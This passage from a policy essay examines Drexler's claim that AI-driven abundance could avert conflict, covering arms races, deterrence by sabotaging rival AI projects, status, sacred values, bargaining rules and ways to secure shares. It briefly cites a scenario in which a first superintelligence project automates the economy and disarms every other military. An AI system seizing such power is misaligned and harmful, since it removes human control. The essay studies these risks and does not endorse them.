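In his uncertainty essay, Drexler predicts the order in which the necessary technologies will appear. Provably secure software would come first and make structured transparency possible. Vast manufacturing capacity would follow, then the ability to design and deploy new systems at scale. Overwhelming defences would come last because they depend on everything else. It is encouraging that verification would arrive before the factories, but for a while states could build almost anything without having defences against what their rivals built.

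The defences could also provoke the attack they were meant to prevent. If one state is about to finish a shield, its rival faces the kind of large, rapid shift in power that Powell warns about, and has a reason to strike before the shield is finished. President Reagan met a milder form of this problem at Reykjavik in 1986, when he offered to share his planned missile shield with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the offer seriously when the United States wouldn't even share its milking machines.

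Building the defences in small, matched steps would help, because no single step would then be worth a war. Drexler wants the transition to be incremental, although he expects AI to speed up the steps. The pivot he describes comes late, so a lot of arms racing would happen before it.

Researchers disagree about whether this period should be short or long. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity in which states misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps expects uncertainty to cause mistakes, whereas Drexler expects it to encourage restraint. Her solution also depends on openness, which states usually give up first when they race.

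Even a short transition might be long enough for a last scramble. If everyone expects plenty to arrive soon, and expects each party's share to depend on what it holds at that point, they have reason to grab chips, energy sites and allies in the final years before it. As an illustration, suppose a party has logarithmic utility, cares equally about each year, and expects to enjoy its share for ten times as long as the scramble lasts. It would give up as much as 84 per cent of its present income to raise that share from 50 to 60 per cent. The figure is the same whether the total grows tenfold or a thousandfold. The scramble gets less attractive only if the parties settle the shares beforehand, or if grabbing things early doesn't secure a larger share.

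### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can survive the transition to advanced AI by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying on a dangerous system and covertly interfering with its training, and could go as far as bombing data centres. If every government knows that its own project would be sabotaged in this way, none should try to race ahead.

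Deterrence through sabotage is attractive because it doesn't require states to trust each other. If sabotage reliably stops a rival from gaining a decisive lead, the chance of a later betrayal falls, and so does the reason for a full-scale war. But unlike mutual assured destruction, which succeeds when nobody attacks, this system may need a state to attack to keep it working. That state must judge when a rival's training run has become dangerous enough to justify an attack.

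In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller considers sabotage from the target's side and suggests several reasons why it would be hard to keep within limits. Cyberattacks and covert operations can be cheap, so a state may try them even if they will probably fail. The victim may not know whom to punish. Threatening to answer in kind won't stop a state that is already losing the race, because it might happily lose its own weaker AI programme if its rival lost a stronger one. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so a false report of a breakthrough could start a war.

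Fearon doubts that coming second in the AI race would leave a nuclear power helpless. If advanced AI can't cancel out that country's nuclear weapons, it has much less reason to bomb a rival's data centres. China's leaders might not even want to, since Mueller suggests they could let American companies do the expensive pioneering, copy the results, and try to put them to better use.

Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, and carrying it out may hurt the state that made it too much to be worth doing. A warning only describes what would happen anyway, such as the risk of national destruction if the race continues. *Coercive Cooperation* argues that warnings are more believable and less provocative, although a frightened government may mistake a warning for a threat.

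Mueller divides the ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into protecting them, threatening retaliation, and offering rewards that make peace more attractive than attacking. The rewards include sharing technology, which comes closest to the Paretotopian offer. Rewards are also the easiest of the three for a suspicious rival to dismiss, because a state can harden its own data centres today but has to trust others to deliver a share of future wealth.

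## What do people fight over that production cannot supply?

Even if good defences made every state safe and everyone trusted the promised shares, people might still fight over first place, a holy city or the right to give orders, because no amount of production creates more of them.

### Positional goods

Economists call a good positional if its value depends on having more of it or ranking higher than other people. Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He argued that as ordinary goods become cheap, people put more money and effort into competing for things whose supply can't grow, such as a secluded house or a job managing other people. If he was right, growth pushes people into contests that most of them must lose. A degree, for example, helps somebody get a good job until most applicants have one, and then employers start asking for a second.

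In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one question, respondents chose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, you earn $50,000 a year and other people earn $25,000. In the second, you earn $100,000 and other people earn $200,000. About half chose the first, accepting half the income in order to earn more than others. Respondents cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about it in vacation time. Hemenway told Harvard Magazine that he expected people to judge visible things such as cars by comparison, but not clothespins. Solnick added that people don't want to share school funding with other districts, since other people's children will compete with their own.

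Later surveys found a similar pattern. In a representative Swedish sample, Fredrik Carlsson, Olof Johansson-Stenman and Peter Martinsson (2007) found that people cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but perhaps not at all about how their leisure compared. But these choices were all hypothetical, and someone might prefer a world where they out-earn others for a practical reason. If everyone else earns twice as much as you do, they will outbid you for the nicest houses.

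The Harvard result is less damaging to Drexler than it looks. Suppose people have logarithmic utility and also care about the ratio between their income and everyone else's. Choosing the first world then means giving the ratio at least half as much weight as their own income. Now offer someone who earns $50,000, while others earn $25,000, a thousandfold rise that multiplies everyone else's income by 4,000. They fall from twice the general level to half of it, as in the survey, but they would refuse only if they gave the ratio about five times as much weight as their own income. (This is an illustration, and the survey didn't ask about anything so large.)

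In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler replies that everyone could live well even with unequal fortunes. This should satisfy people who are already near the top and people who mostly want a comfortable life. It offers much less to people who want to move up, because their rank would not change if everyone's wealth grew in proportion.

The economist Robert Frank suggested a better solution in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985). He argued that the most productive people in a firm tend to earn less than they contribute, while the least productive earn more. In effect, the most productive pay their colleagues to accept a lower rank. Anyone who dislikes the arrangement can join another firm and rank higher there. A state could similarly pay its rival to accept second place by letting it have more of the new wealth, but the rival might then use that wealth to compete for first.

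### Status and honour between states

*Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) defines status as a position relative to some comparison group, which affects who defers to whom. If one state rises, another has to fall, or membership of the group has to mean a little less. Reputation, a belief about how a state tends to behave based on what it has done before, is different because several states can all have a reputation for keeping their promises.

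Status and a reputation for standing firm can both be useful. A state that others expect to stand firm may get its way without fighting, so its government might have a practical reason to defend a worthless island. Dafoe and colleagues think it is largely futile to ask whether leaders want status for its own sake or for what it brings, because the motives are so entangled. But the difference matters for Drexler's argument, because safety and wealth from other sources can replace status only for governments that want status in order to get safety and wealth.

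Fighting for a reputation may not work. Three scholars who separately examined records of past crises found little evidence that leaders judged a rival's threats by its earlier behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because officials rarely write down what their colleagues already know.

The best evidence that status contributes to war comes from *Status Deficits and War* (Renshon, 2016). Renshon estimates each state's status from the diplomats that other states send it, giving more weight to diplomats from high-status states. He finds that states are significantly more likely to start wars and lesser disputes when they have less status than their military and economic strength would lead them to expect, especially if they fall short within their own peer group. Starting or winning a conflict also tends to raise a state's status over the next five and ten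 years. Dissatisfied states often choose opponents that are weaker than they are but have higher status.

In experiments, some with senior political and military leaders, Renshon also found that people worried about losing status were more willing to put further money into a failing investment, although having power weakened this effect. This could help explain why governments continue wars that are going badly.

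However, diplomats are an imperfect measure of status, since governments also send them to places where they have a lot of business. Earlier studies disagreed about whether a gap between a state's status and its strength led to war. Renshon's results are correlations, so something else may cause both the low status and the fighting.

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow collected data on wars since 1648 and concluded in *The Past and Future of War* that leading and rising powers went to war for standing far more often than for security or material interest. By his count, standing accounted for 58 per cent of the motives, security for 18 per cent and material interest for less than a tenth. If he is right, even ending all competition over resources would have prevented few of these wars. But the figures depend on one scholar's judgement of what leaders wanted, often centuries ago, and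 most leaders wanted several things at once. Lebow expects wars among these powers to become much rarer, because war no longer wins a country much admiration.

Abundance could make status disputes worse if it arrived unevenly. In Renshon's account, a state expects more deference as it grows stronger. Germany's economy grew quickly before 1914, and its leaders thought that Britain and France were denying it the status it had earned. They built a huge fleet, collected colonies that were mostly worthless and provoked crises over Morocco. The leaders of a country that AI made suddenly rich might feel just as slighted if the older powers treated it as they always had.

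Recognition is one possible remedy. *The Status of Status in World Politics*, a review of four books, describes Michelle Murray's argument that power transitions turn into spirals of conflict mainly because established powers refuse to recognise the status that rising powers claim. In 1818, three years after Waterloo, the states that had defeated Napoleon admitted France to their councils as an equal, and they avoided a general war for decades. The G7 admitted Russia in the 1990s but suspended it in 2014 after it annexed Crimea. Membership is easy to offer, but it won't satisfy a government that wants a say over its neighbours.

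States can also compete in different fields. Dafoe and colleagues note that actors who rank low in one hierarchy sometimes leave it and form another where they can do better. One country might take pride in its science, for example, and another in its football or its foreign aid. This works well for small and middling states, and for most individuals. I doubt it would do much to reduce rivalry between the United States and China, which measure themselves mainly against each other.

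### Sacred values

Some people refuse to trade certain things for any amount of money. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how such people respond when offered a trade. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Nearly half of the settlers thought it was never permissible to give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. Roughly four-fifths of the refugees were as absolute about the Palestinian right of return, and more than half of the students were as absolute about both the right of return and Jerusalem.

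The researchers randomly assigned each person to hear one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. One version contained only a painful compromise. Another added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession from the other side instead. Here is one of the two deals they used with each group:

| Group | Painful compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
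| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |

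The material benefit made people who opposed the compromise but didn't hold the issue sacred less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect. It made those who held the issue sacred angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Among this second group, the symbolic concession roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at a suicide attack. It didn't make people more confident that the deal would work, so they weren't simply expecting a better outcome.

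One of the material offers, tested in a second experiment, was close to Drexler's. The researchers told some settlers that Israelis would "live in peace and prosperity" in return for recognising the legitimacy of the refugees' right of return. This promise of a good life also increased opposition among settlers who held the issue sacred, so the problem isn't only that money looks like a bribe.

These results call for caution because people were reacting to imaginary deals, and some of the effects were weaker than others. A billion dollars a year also came to less than $200 per Israeli, far short of a thousandfold expansion. Other psychologists have argued that many sacred values are only "pseudosacred", meaning that people will give them up for a large enough offer. Nobody has tested this with sums as large as Drexler's. But if larger offers cause more outrage, as Ginges and colleagues predicted,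 they could easily end the negotiations before anyone offered enough.

A new technology can become sacred too. In The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), the anthropologist Scott Atran reports that offers of money backfired in the same way over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. If a country came to see its AI programme as a matter of national dignity, offering it money to accept limits might make its people less willing to agree.

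Symbolic concessions, which seem the obvious alternative, are hard for the side that makes them. One concession that calmed refugees, Israeli recognition that their right of return was legitimate, outraged the settlers in the second experiment. Each side therefore has to do something that its own absolutists find intolerable. The experiments suggest that absolutists tolerate it better if the other side does the same, so the two concessions probably have to be made together.

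*Reframing Sacred Values*, by Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod, examines ways to present an issue so that people can compromise without feeling they have betrayed their values. In 1945 the United States demanded Japan's surrender but let the emperor keep his throne, which made defeat easier for many Japanese to accept. To do this, the Americans had to work out what the Japanese cared about most rather than how much money they wanted.

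Abundance could still help indirectly. If both sides grow rich without anyone making the money conditional on concessions over Jerusalem, there is no forbidden trade to be angry about. People who don't hold the issue sacred, including more than half of the settlers surveyed, would also have more to lose from a war. But a few absolutists can do great harm. In 1995, one of them assassinated the Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, to stop him from giving up land.

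### Are some things really indivisible?

Fearon considered indivisible issues as another possible reason for rational states to fight, but doubted that they explain much. Most disputes have several parts, so a side that gives way on one can gain on another. Even if only one side can have something, the sides could take turns or draw lots. Fearon thought that when an issue can't be divided in practice, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the issue itself.

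Monica Toft argues in *The Geography of Ethnic Violence* (2003) that governments refuse to give up even poor provinces because they fear setting a precedent. Russia, which had many other minorities, fought to keep Chechnya, while Czechoslovakia, which had only two main nations, split peacefully in 1993. A richer Russia might have cared less about Chechnya's oil, but it would still have worried that other regions would try to leave.

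Stacie Goddard argues in *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy* (2010) that politicians make territory indivisible by how they justify their claims to it. Once a leader has told supporters that the land is theirs by sacred right, he can't easily accept half of it. If politicians can create the problem, they may also be able to undo it. Northern Ireland looked like an all-or-nothing dispute until 1998, when the Good Friday Agreement let its people be British, Irish or both, and left the choice between the United Kingdom and a united Ireland to a future majority.

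Disputes over holy places are harder to settle. In *War on Sacred Grounds* (2009), Ron Hassner argues that believers see a sacred site as a single whole with fixed boundaries and no substitute, so they can't accept part of it or a different one. But he thinks political leaders can sometimes manage a site with religious authorities' help. After Israel captured Jerusalem's Old City in 1967, it left the mosque compound on the Temple Mount under Muslim administration. Leading rabbis told Jews not to enter, in case they walked on the holiest ground. For many years this kept Jewish and Muslim worshippers apart better than a partition probably would have.

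People share some holy places by dividing both the space and the time. Jews and Muslims use different parts of the Cave of the Patriarchs in Hebron, and each group has the whole building to itself on ten days a year. The arrangement has lasted since the 1990s, but Israel imposed it after a settler murdered 29 Muslims there, and Israeli soldiers enforce it. Two great powers would have no higher authority to impose or enforce such an arrangement between them.

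Lotteries have a similar problem. Suppose a site is worth 100 to each of two equal states, and a war over it would do 20 worth of damage to each. War is then worth 30 to each on average and a coin toss is worth 50, so both should prefer the toss. But the loser of the toss gets nothing, and could still expect 30 by fighting. As Powell pointed out, this turns indivisibility into another commitment problem. The loser would accept the result only if war would do it more than 50 worth of damage, and abundance might raise the damage that far by giving it more to lose. This supports Drexler's case, but only for governments that are willing to weigh the site against wealth. I know of no case where states have settled a serious dispute over a holy place by lot, and believers would probably find the idea insulting.

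### Power over other people

The desire to dominate others is the hardest case for the Paretotopian argument. Rivals can seek status in different hierarchies or exchange apologies, but if one person wants to be obeyed by another who wants to be free, they can't both be satisfied. In a roundtable on Renshon's book *Fighting for Status*, published by H-Diplo | ISSF, Barry O'Neill distinguishes power over someone from power to do something. AI could give everyone much more power to do things, such as curing diseases or travelling to other planets, but people can only gain power over others if those others lose some control of their own lives.

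Some people will pay for such power even when it brings them nothing else. In experiments published in 2020, Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman found that a substantial share of participants accepted less money to decide how much someone else received. The stakes were small, and deciding a stranger's payment is very different from ruling a country. But people who enjoy power are probably more likely to seek high office, so this preference may be more common among leaders than among students in a laboratory.

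Greater wealth could even make domination more common. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that free workers were cheaper than slaves in the end, and that owners kept slaves partly because they loved to domineer. He thought sugar and tobacco planters could afford this because their crops were so profitable, while corn growers could not. Later historians have shown that slavery was often very profitable, so Smith probably underestimated how much owners were motivated by profit. But if he was even partly right, some people will spend more on dominating others as they get richer.

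AI might provide harmless substitutes for power over other people. Someone who likes giving orders could command a household of robots or rule an empire in a game. This would satisfy some people, perhaps many, but not anyone who specifically wants other human beings to submit.

Drexler links the desire for power over others to security, and I think he is right to. If this desire can't be satisfied fairly, the alternative is to prevent anyone from acting on it, which depends on defences and on keeping power spread out. But defences between states wouldn't protect a ruler's own subjects, so the worry Drexler raised in *Engines of Creation* about rulers who no longer need their subjects' labour would remain. Such a ruler could live in great abundance and still have no reason to share it.

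## How should the gains be divided, and from what baseline?

Rivals would also have to divide the things that production can supply, and knowing that everyone could gain hardly narrows the choice of how to divide them. If two states start with 0.5 units each and the total grows by half, neither loses as long as each gets at least a third of the new total. If the total grows a thousandfold, each needs only 0.05 per cent of the new total to avoid a loss.

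The answer also depends on the baseline, which is the outcome each party expects without a deal and measures its gain against. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* compares outcomes with "the current state". Today's holdings are the easiest baseline to agree on, because anyone can look them up, but they are the right one only if nothing will grow without a deal. A state that leads in AI will probably argue that it would get most of the growth anyway, and measure its gains from the likely result of an unrestrained race. A state with a strong army might include in its baseline what it could take by force.

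Suppose a race would waste half of 1,000 units and leave 450 to the leader and 50 to the follower. A deal that gives the follower 40 units would make it eighty times richer than it is today, but still leave it 10 units worse off than the race would. The leader could honestly call the offer generous and the follower could honestly call it a loss, because one is comparing it with today and the other with the race.

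### Two rules for sharing a surplus

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing gains between two parties: the best division is the one that maximizes the product of their gains in utility over their baselines. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions at once. No available division would be better for both parties, parties in identical positions receive equal gains, the units used to measure each party's utility don't affect the result, and neither does removing an option that wasn't chosen.

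In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the last condition and proposed a different rule. They first work out the most each party could gain if the other got only its baseline. Each party then receives the same fraction of its own maximum.

With linear utility, the two rules agree in the race example. A deal saves the 500 units that the race would waste, and each side gets half of them on top of its baseline, which makes 700 for the leader and 300 for the follower. The next table adds logarithmic utility and a baseline of war. It assumes that a war would destroy half of the total, that the leader would win nine times out of ten and take everything left, and that the loser would keep what it has today. (All of these figures are illustrations.)

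| Baseline | Both rules, linear utility | Nash, logarithmic utility | Kalai-Smorodinsky, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's holdings (0.5 each) | 500 to 500 | 500 to 500 | 500 to 500 |
| A race (450 to 50) | 700 to 300 | 755 to 245 | 746 to 254 |
| A war | 700 to 300 | 816 to 184 | 776 to 224 |

Logarithmic utility hurts the follower because even a modest share is a large improvement on its low baseline, so both rules can satisfy it with little. The threat of war hurts it further. War would leave each side with about the same amount on average as the race, but under logarithmic utility the leader would value that gamble only as much as a certain 251 units, and the follower only as much as a certain 1 unit. The leader's threat is therefore weaker than in the race, but the follower has much more to fear from war.

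These numbers offer some support for Drexler's claim that a vast expansion reduces "concerns over competing notions of fairness". If the follower has to accept the race as the baseline, Nash's rule gives it 245 units instead of 500, so it loses 0.71 on the log scale. It still gains 6.2 over today. If the total grew only tenfold and the race divided it in the same proportions, the follower would lose the same 0.71 out of a possible gain of 2.3. If the total grew by only half, the follower would end up with less than it has now.

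But the follower would get 50 units from the race without any deal, so the deal itself accounts for only 1.6 of that 6.2. The baseline matters even more to the leader. A deal that gives the leader 755 units is worth 0.52 more to it than the race, but a deal that gives it 500 is worth only 0.11 more. The leader would therefore give up four-fifths of its gain from signing if it agreed to measure from today's holdings. These proportions stay the same however large the total is, as long as the results of the race grow with it. Drexler's claim therefore holds only if the parties think they need a deal to get the abundance at all. If the race wasted less and left the leader with 600 units, the leader would refuse an equal split.

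*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares several such rules and notes that under Nash's, a party can lose when there is more to share. Suppose two countries will get nothing unless they agree, and that they can agree on 75 units each. A new technology then adds the option of 100 for the first and 70 for the second. Nash's rule picks the new option because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75. The second country gets 5 units less, so it has a reason to oppose the technology even though the total is larger. This wouldn't happen if the countries were splitting a single pile, as in the table.

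### Would people refuse a small share of a fortune?

A party that cares only about its own resources will take a small share of something enormous if the alternative is worse. Economists use the ultimatum game to test whether people do this. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Novakova and Flegr (2013), in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, report that people reject more than half of offers that give them 20 per cent of the money or less.

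For years, raising the stakes in ultimatum games seemed to make little difference. Lisa Cameron raised them fortyfold in Indonesia and found no change in the offers. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues raised them a thousandfold. They ran the game in eight villages in north-east India for sums from 20 rupees (about 40 cents) to 20,000 rupees, a little more than an average year's income there. To get enough low offers to study, they told proposers that the rational choice was to offer as little as possible. Nearly all offers were below 30 per cent of the sum.

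As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary of the paper, reports that they rejected only one of 24 offers at the highest stakes, but more than a quarter at the second-highest stakes, which were about a month's income. With only 24 offers, the true rejection rate at the highest stakes could plausibly be as high as a fifth.

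The stakes varied a thousandfold, the same factor as in Drexler's example, and the result mostly supports him. Most people accept an unfair share when even that would change their lives. But the proposers offered smaller percentages as the stakes rose, so abundance may make agreement more likely and the terms less equal.

Other studies give less reason to expect that people will drop their demands as the stakes rise. Novakova and Flegr asked 524 Czech biology students for the smallest share they would accept of imaginary sums between about $1 and $10,000. The average fell from 42 per cent for the smallest sum to 30 per cent for the largest, so a typical student said they would turn down nearly $3,000. Refusing imaginary money is easier than refusing real money, however. In *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (2019), Larney, Rotella and Barclay combined 31 studies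 that used real money and found that stakes had almost no effect on what proposers offered in ultimatum games. They analysed only the offers, so their result doesn't contradict the fall in rejections in India.

A follower in an AI race loses less by refusing an offer than these players did, because it still expects 50 units from the race, while a villager who refused got nothing. The follower may also bargain with the same rival again, so it could turn down a poor offer now to get a better one later.

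### When both sides want to be fair

Talks can fail even if neither side is greedy, because the parties may follow different principles for choosing among deals that would benefit them both. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. In their simplest example, two players must both choose the same one of two outcomes or get nothing. The first outcome gives them 4 and 1, and the second gives them 2 each. A reasonable person could defend either outcome, or a coin toss between them. The first has the largest total, the second is best for the worse-off player, and the coin toss gives the largest product of average gains (3 × 1.5).

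The researchers trained AI agents separately and then made them play together. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In lopsided games like the one above, cooperation fell sharply when two agents followed different fairness rules. In one game, some agents mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it.

Agents that could accept several rules did much better. In the simplest game, they failed to coordinate only when they shared no acceptable rule. However, a flexible agent followed whichever rule a stubborn partner insisted on, which gives designers a reason to build stubborn negotiators. The games were small, the agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, and the amount at stake never grew, so the results show how such failures happen but not whether abundance would prevent them.

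Governments have had the same trouble with climate change. Nearly every country would gain if the world cut its emissions, but they have argued for decades over whether to share the burden according to population, past emissions or ability to pay. Economic theory won't settle such arguments. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks which division a society could most easily maintain as a norm, and the answer can be Nash's rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule or an equal split of the money, depending on the assumptions.

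Abundance could discourage holding out, but again only if the parties would lose it by failing to agree. Suppose the leader insists on 755 units because it uses the race as its baseline, while the follower insists on 500 because it uses today. Each can hold out or accept the other's terms, and if both hold out there is no deal. Assuming logarithmic utility, the table shows how likely the other side must be to give way for holding out to be worthwhile.

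| If there is no deal | Leader holds out above | Follower holds out above |
|---|---|---|
| They race (450 to 50) | 20% | 69% |
| Both keep what they have today | 94% | 90% |

### Making the baseline worse

A party can also get a larger share by damaging the other side's alternatives. If the leader used export controls or sabotage to cut the follower's expected payoff in a race from 50 units to 5, the leader's share under Nash's rule with logarithmic utility would rise from 755 units to 845. The leader would not have produced anything extra, and the follower would have good reason to retaliate.

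*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) shows that some rules encourage this more than others. In its model, two parties build weapons and then divide disputed land. Each side's weapons improve its chances in a fight, and therefore its bargaining position, but building them takes labour that could have produced something useful.

If the parties are alike, both do best under the equal sacrifice rule, where each gives up the same amount relative to the best deal it could have hoped for. They do worst if they split the surplus over the baseline equally, because that directly rewards a stronger threat. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule falls in between. So negotiators have a practical reason to treat threats as illegitimate, even if everyone knows the other side could carry them out. Equal sacrifice is still best for both when the parties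 differ, if the land is valuable enough. If they are very different or the land is worth little, no rule is best for both.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, add trade to a model of this kind, with two identical countries. If the gains from trade are large enough, the countries can keep the peace without any weapons under at least one of the other two rules (equal sacrifice or splitting the surplus), but under Nash's rule they always arm to some extent. When trade is that valuable, each country would rather own half of the disputed resource and have a trading partner than own all of it. Larger gains reduce arming in this model, as Drexler would hope, but they do so because each country needs the other's goods, and AI could weaken that need.

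### Who counts as a party?

Who counts as a party may matter more than which rule divides the gains. Dividing the total by today's output would give the United States about 26 per cent and India less than 4, while dividing it by population would give the United States about 4 per cent and India nearly 18. If the total grew a thousandfold, even a division by population would be bearable for Americans, because they would still be about 160 times as rich as they are now, while Indians would be about 5,000 times as rich. If the total grew only tenfold, Americans would be about 60 per cent richer, and an American president would find it very hard to win support for a division by population.

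Most countries have little or no AI industry, so they can neither win a race nor threaten to start one. Bargaining rules protect only parties whose agreement the others need. If two leading states can produce the abundance by themselves, they could leave everyone else with exactly what they have today and still call the result a Pareto improvement. Giving up 1 per cent of a thousandfold total would move each leading state down by only 0.01 on the log scale, while a third country with 0.5 units today would become 20 times richer if it received that 1 per cent. But the small size of the sacrifice doesn't oblige the leading states to make it, and poorer countries would have to bargain with whatever else they have, such as minerals, sites for solar farms or votes at the United Nations.

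Countries have tried to share out future wealth on this principle before. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, and the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention would have required mining companies to share revenue and technology with poorer countries. Nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially at the time, so rich countries were giving up only possible future income. President Reagan still refused to sign, largely because of the mining rules. A 1994 agreement dropped the compulsory transfer of technology, but the United States still hasn't ratified the convention. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that governments will be generous with wealth they don't yet have, though the sums were tiny compared with those Drexler has in mind.

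Treating states as the parties also hides what happens inside them. A country could become a thousand times richer while people who depended on wages ended up poorer. Economists sometimes count such a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. This is the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Almost any division of a thousandfold gain passes it. If one party took 999.9 units and the other fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the winner could easily make up the loss, so the change would pass even if it never did.

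Drexler's argument works only if the losers are actually compensated, because people support or resist a change according to what they expect to receive. Trade with China probably made the United States richer overall, so the winners could have compensated the losers. But David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that in the areas most exposed to Chinese imports, increased government payments replaced only a small part of the lost income. Many of the people who lost income later voted for politicians who promised to restrict trade.

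Drexler's definition also allows some people to lose, since it requires gains only for "almost" everyone and doesn't specify how many can be left out. Leaving out even one per cent of the world's population would exclude about 80 million people.

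## How could a party that falls behind be sure of its share?

An agreement to divide the gains fairly is worth little to the weaker side if the stronger side can later stop sharing. AI could produce an extreme case of this commitment problem. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate almost the whole economy and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. The project could then choose whether to give some power back.

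The weaker side therefore needs some way to make the leader lose more by breaking its promise than by keeping it. Suppose the total has reached 1,000 units and the leader owes the follower 250. If the leader pays, it keeps 750. If it refuses, it keeps 1,000 minus whatever the follower can make it lose, so a selfish leader pays only if it would lose more than 250 by refusing. If the follower has only a 50% chance of punishing it, a leader with logarithmic utility pays only if the punishment could take more than about 440.

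To be sure of its share, a follower must be able to inflict a loss on the leader at least as large as that share. This partly supports Drexler's argument, because a small share of a huge total can be enough to satisfy the follower. A party content with 2 per cent of 1,000 units needs to threaten a loss of only 20. But 20 units is twenty times what both states have today, so the follower's leverage has to grow with the economy. Control of a mine or a shipping route gives leverage only if the new economy still depends on it.

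The table compares six ways of securing a share on the same three questions. The answers are rough judgements and assume that the leader has already pulled well ahead.

| Arrangement | Who could revoke it? | What would that cost them? | How soon would others know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company pledges part of its future profits | The company or its government | A lawsuit and a damaged reputation | When it publishes its accounts, or later if it hides the profits |
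| Foreigners own shares in AI companies | The companies' home government | Lost investment, and perhaps its own assets abroad | At once if it seizes the shares |
| The leader gives others money, AI access or chips | The leader | Very little | Within hours for access, or at the next payment for money |
| Several countries build AI together | The host country or the majority owner | Its partners' money, staff and sites | At once for a seizure, perhaps months for secret copying |
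| Each rival can destroy the other's data centres | Either rival, by secretly protecting or copying its systems | Possibly most of its economy | Hours or days, if monitoring works |
| The sides exchange benefits in stages | Either side | The remaining stages | At the next inspection |

### Pledges and shareholdings

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise to donate a significant part of any profits so large that a company could make them only through breakthroughs that transform the economy. The main reason to ask for the promise early is that its expected cost is low while such profits look unlikely.

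Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company pledges a fifth of any profit above 1 per cent of that. If it earned $5 trillion in a year, it would owe $760 billion, roughly four times what rich countries now give in foreign aid. The company would have good reason to try to avoid paying that much. It could report lower profits by spending the money on data centres, or use its best AI itself instead of selling it. The people meant to benefit might have no right to sue, and any court that heard the case would be subject to the laws of the company's own country. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that the clause is foolproof. It could move a lot of money to people who need it if the law still works, but a rival government couldn't rely on it for its safety.

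Ownership is somewhat harder to cancel than a pledge. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies develop artificial general intelligence while people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The model also includes stronger corporate governance, rules set by the host government, protection against expropriation, and whatever international agreements prove feasible. Foreign shareholders could have a right to profits without equal voting rights, which would make the host government less worried about who bought the shares.

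Shareholdings could be large enough to matter. If the total grew a thousandfold and AI companies ended up with a tenth of it, a rival country that owned a fifth of their shares would have a claim on 2 per cent of the total. In the earlier example, that is about the least that a party with an even chance of winning would accept. Bostrom also describes the model as close to the status quo, so nobody would have to invent a new institution. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, he considers it robust because it relies on property rights already tested in practice.

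But those tests took place among countries that needed each other's trade and investment. In February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They had a good reason, but the freeze shows how quickly a state can lose access to wealth it legally owns abroad. A country whose own AI could produce almost anything would have even less reason to worry about scaring away investors. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that people are unlikely to honour shares in an AI company at all after superintelligence arrives. Shares seem most useful if the leader's advantage is modest and its courts stay independent.

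### Giving other countries part of the benefits

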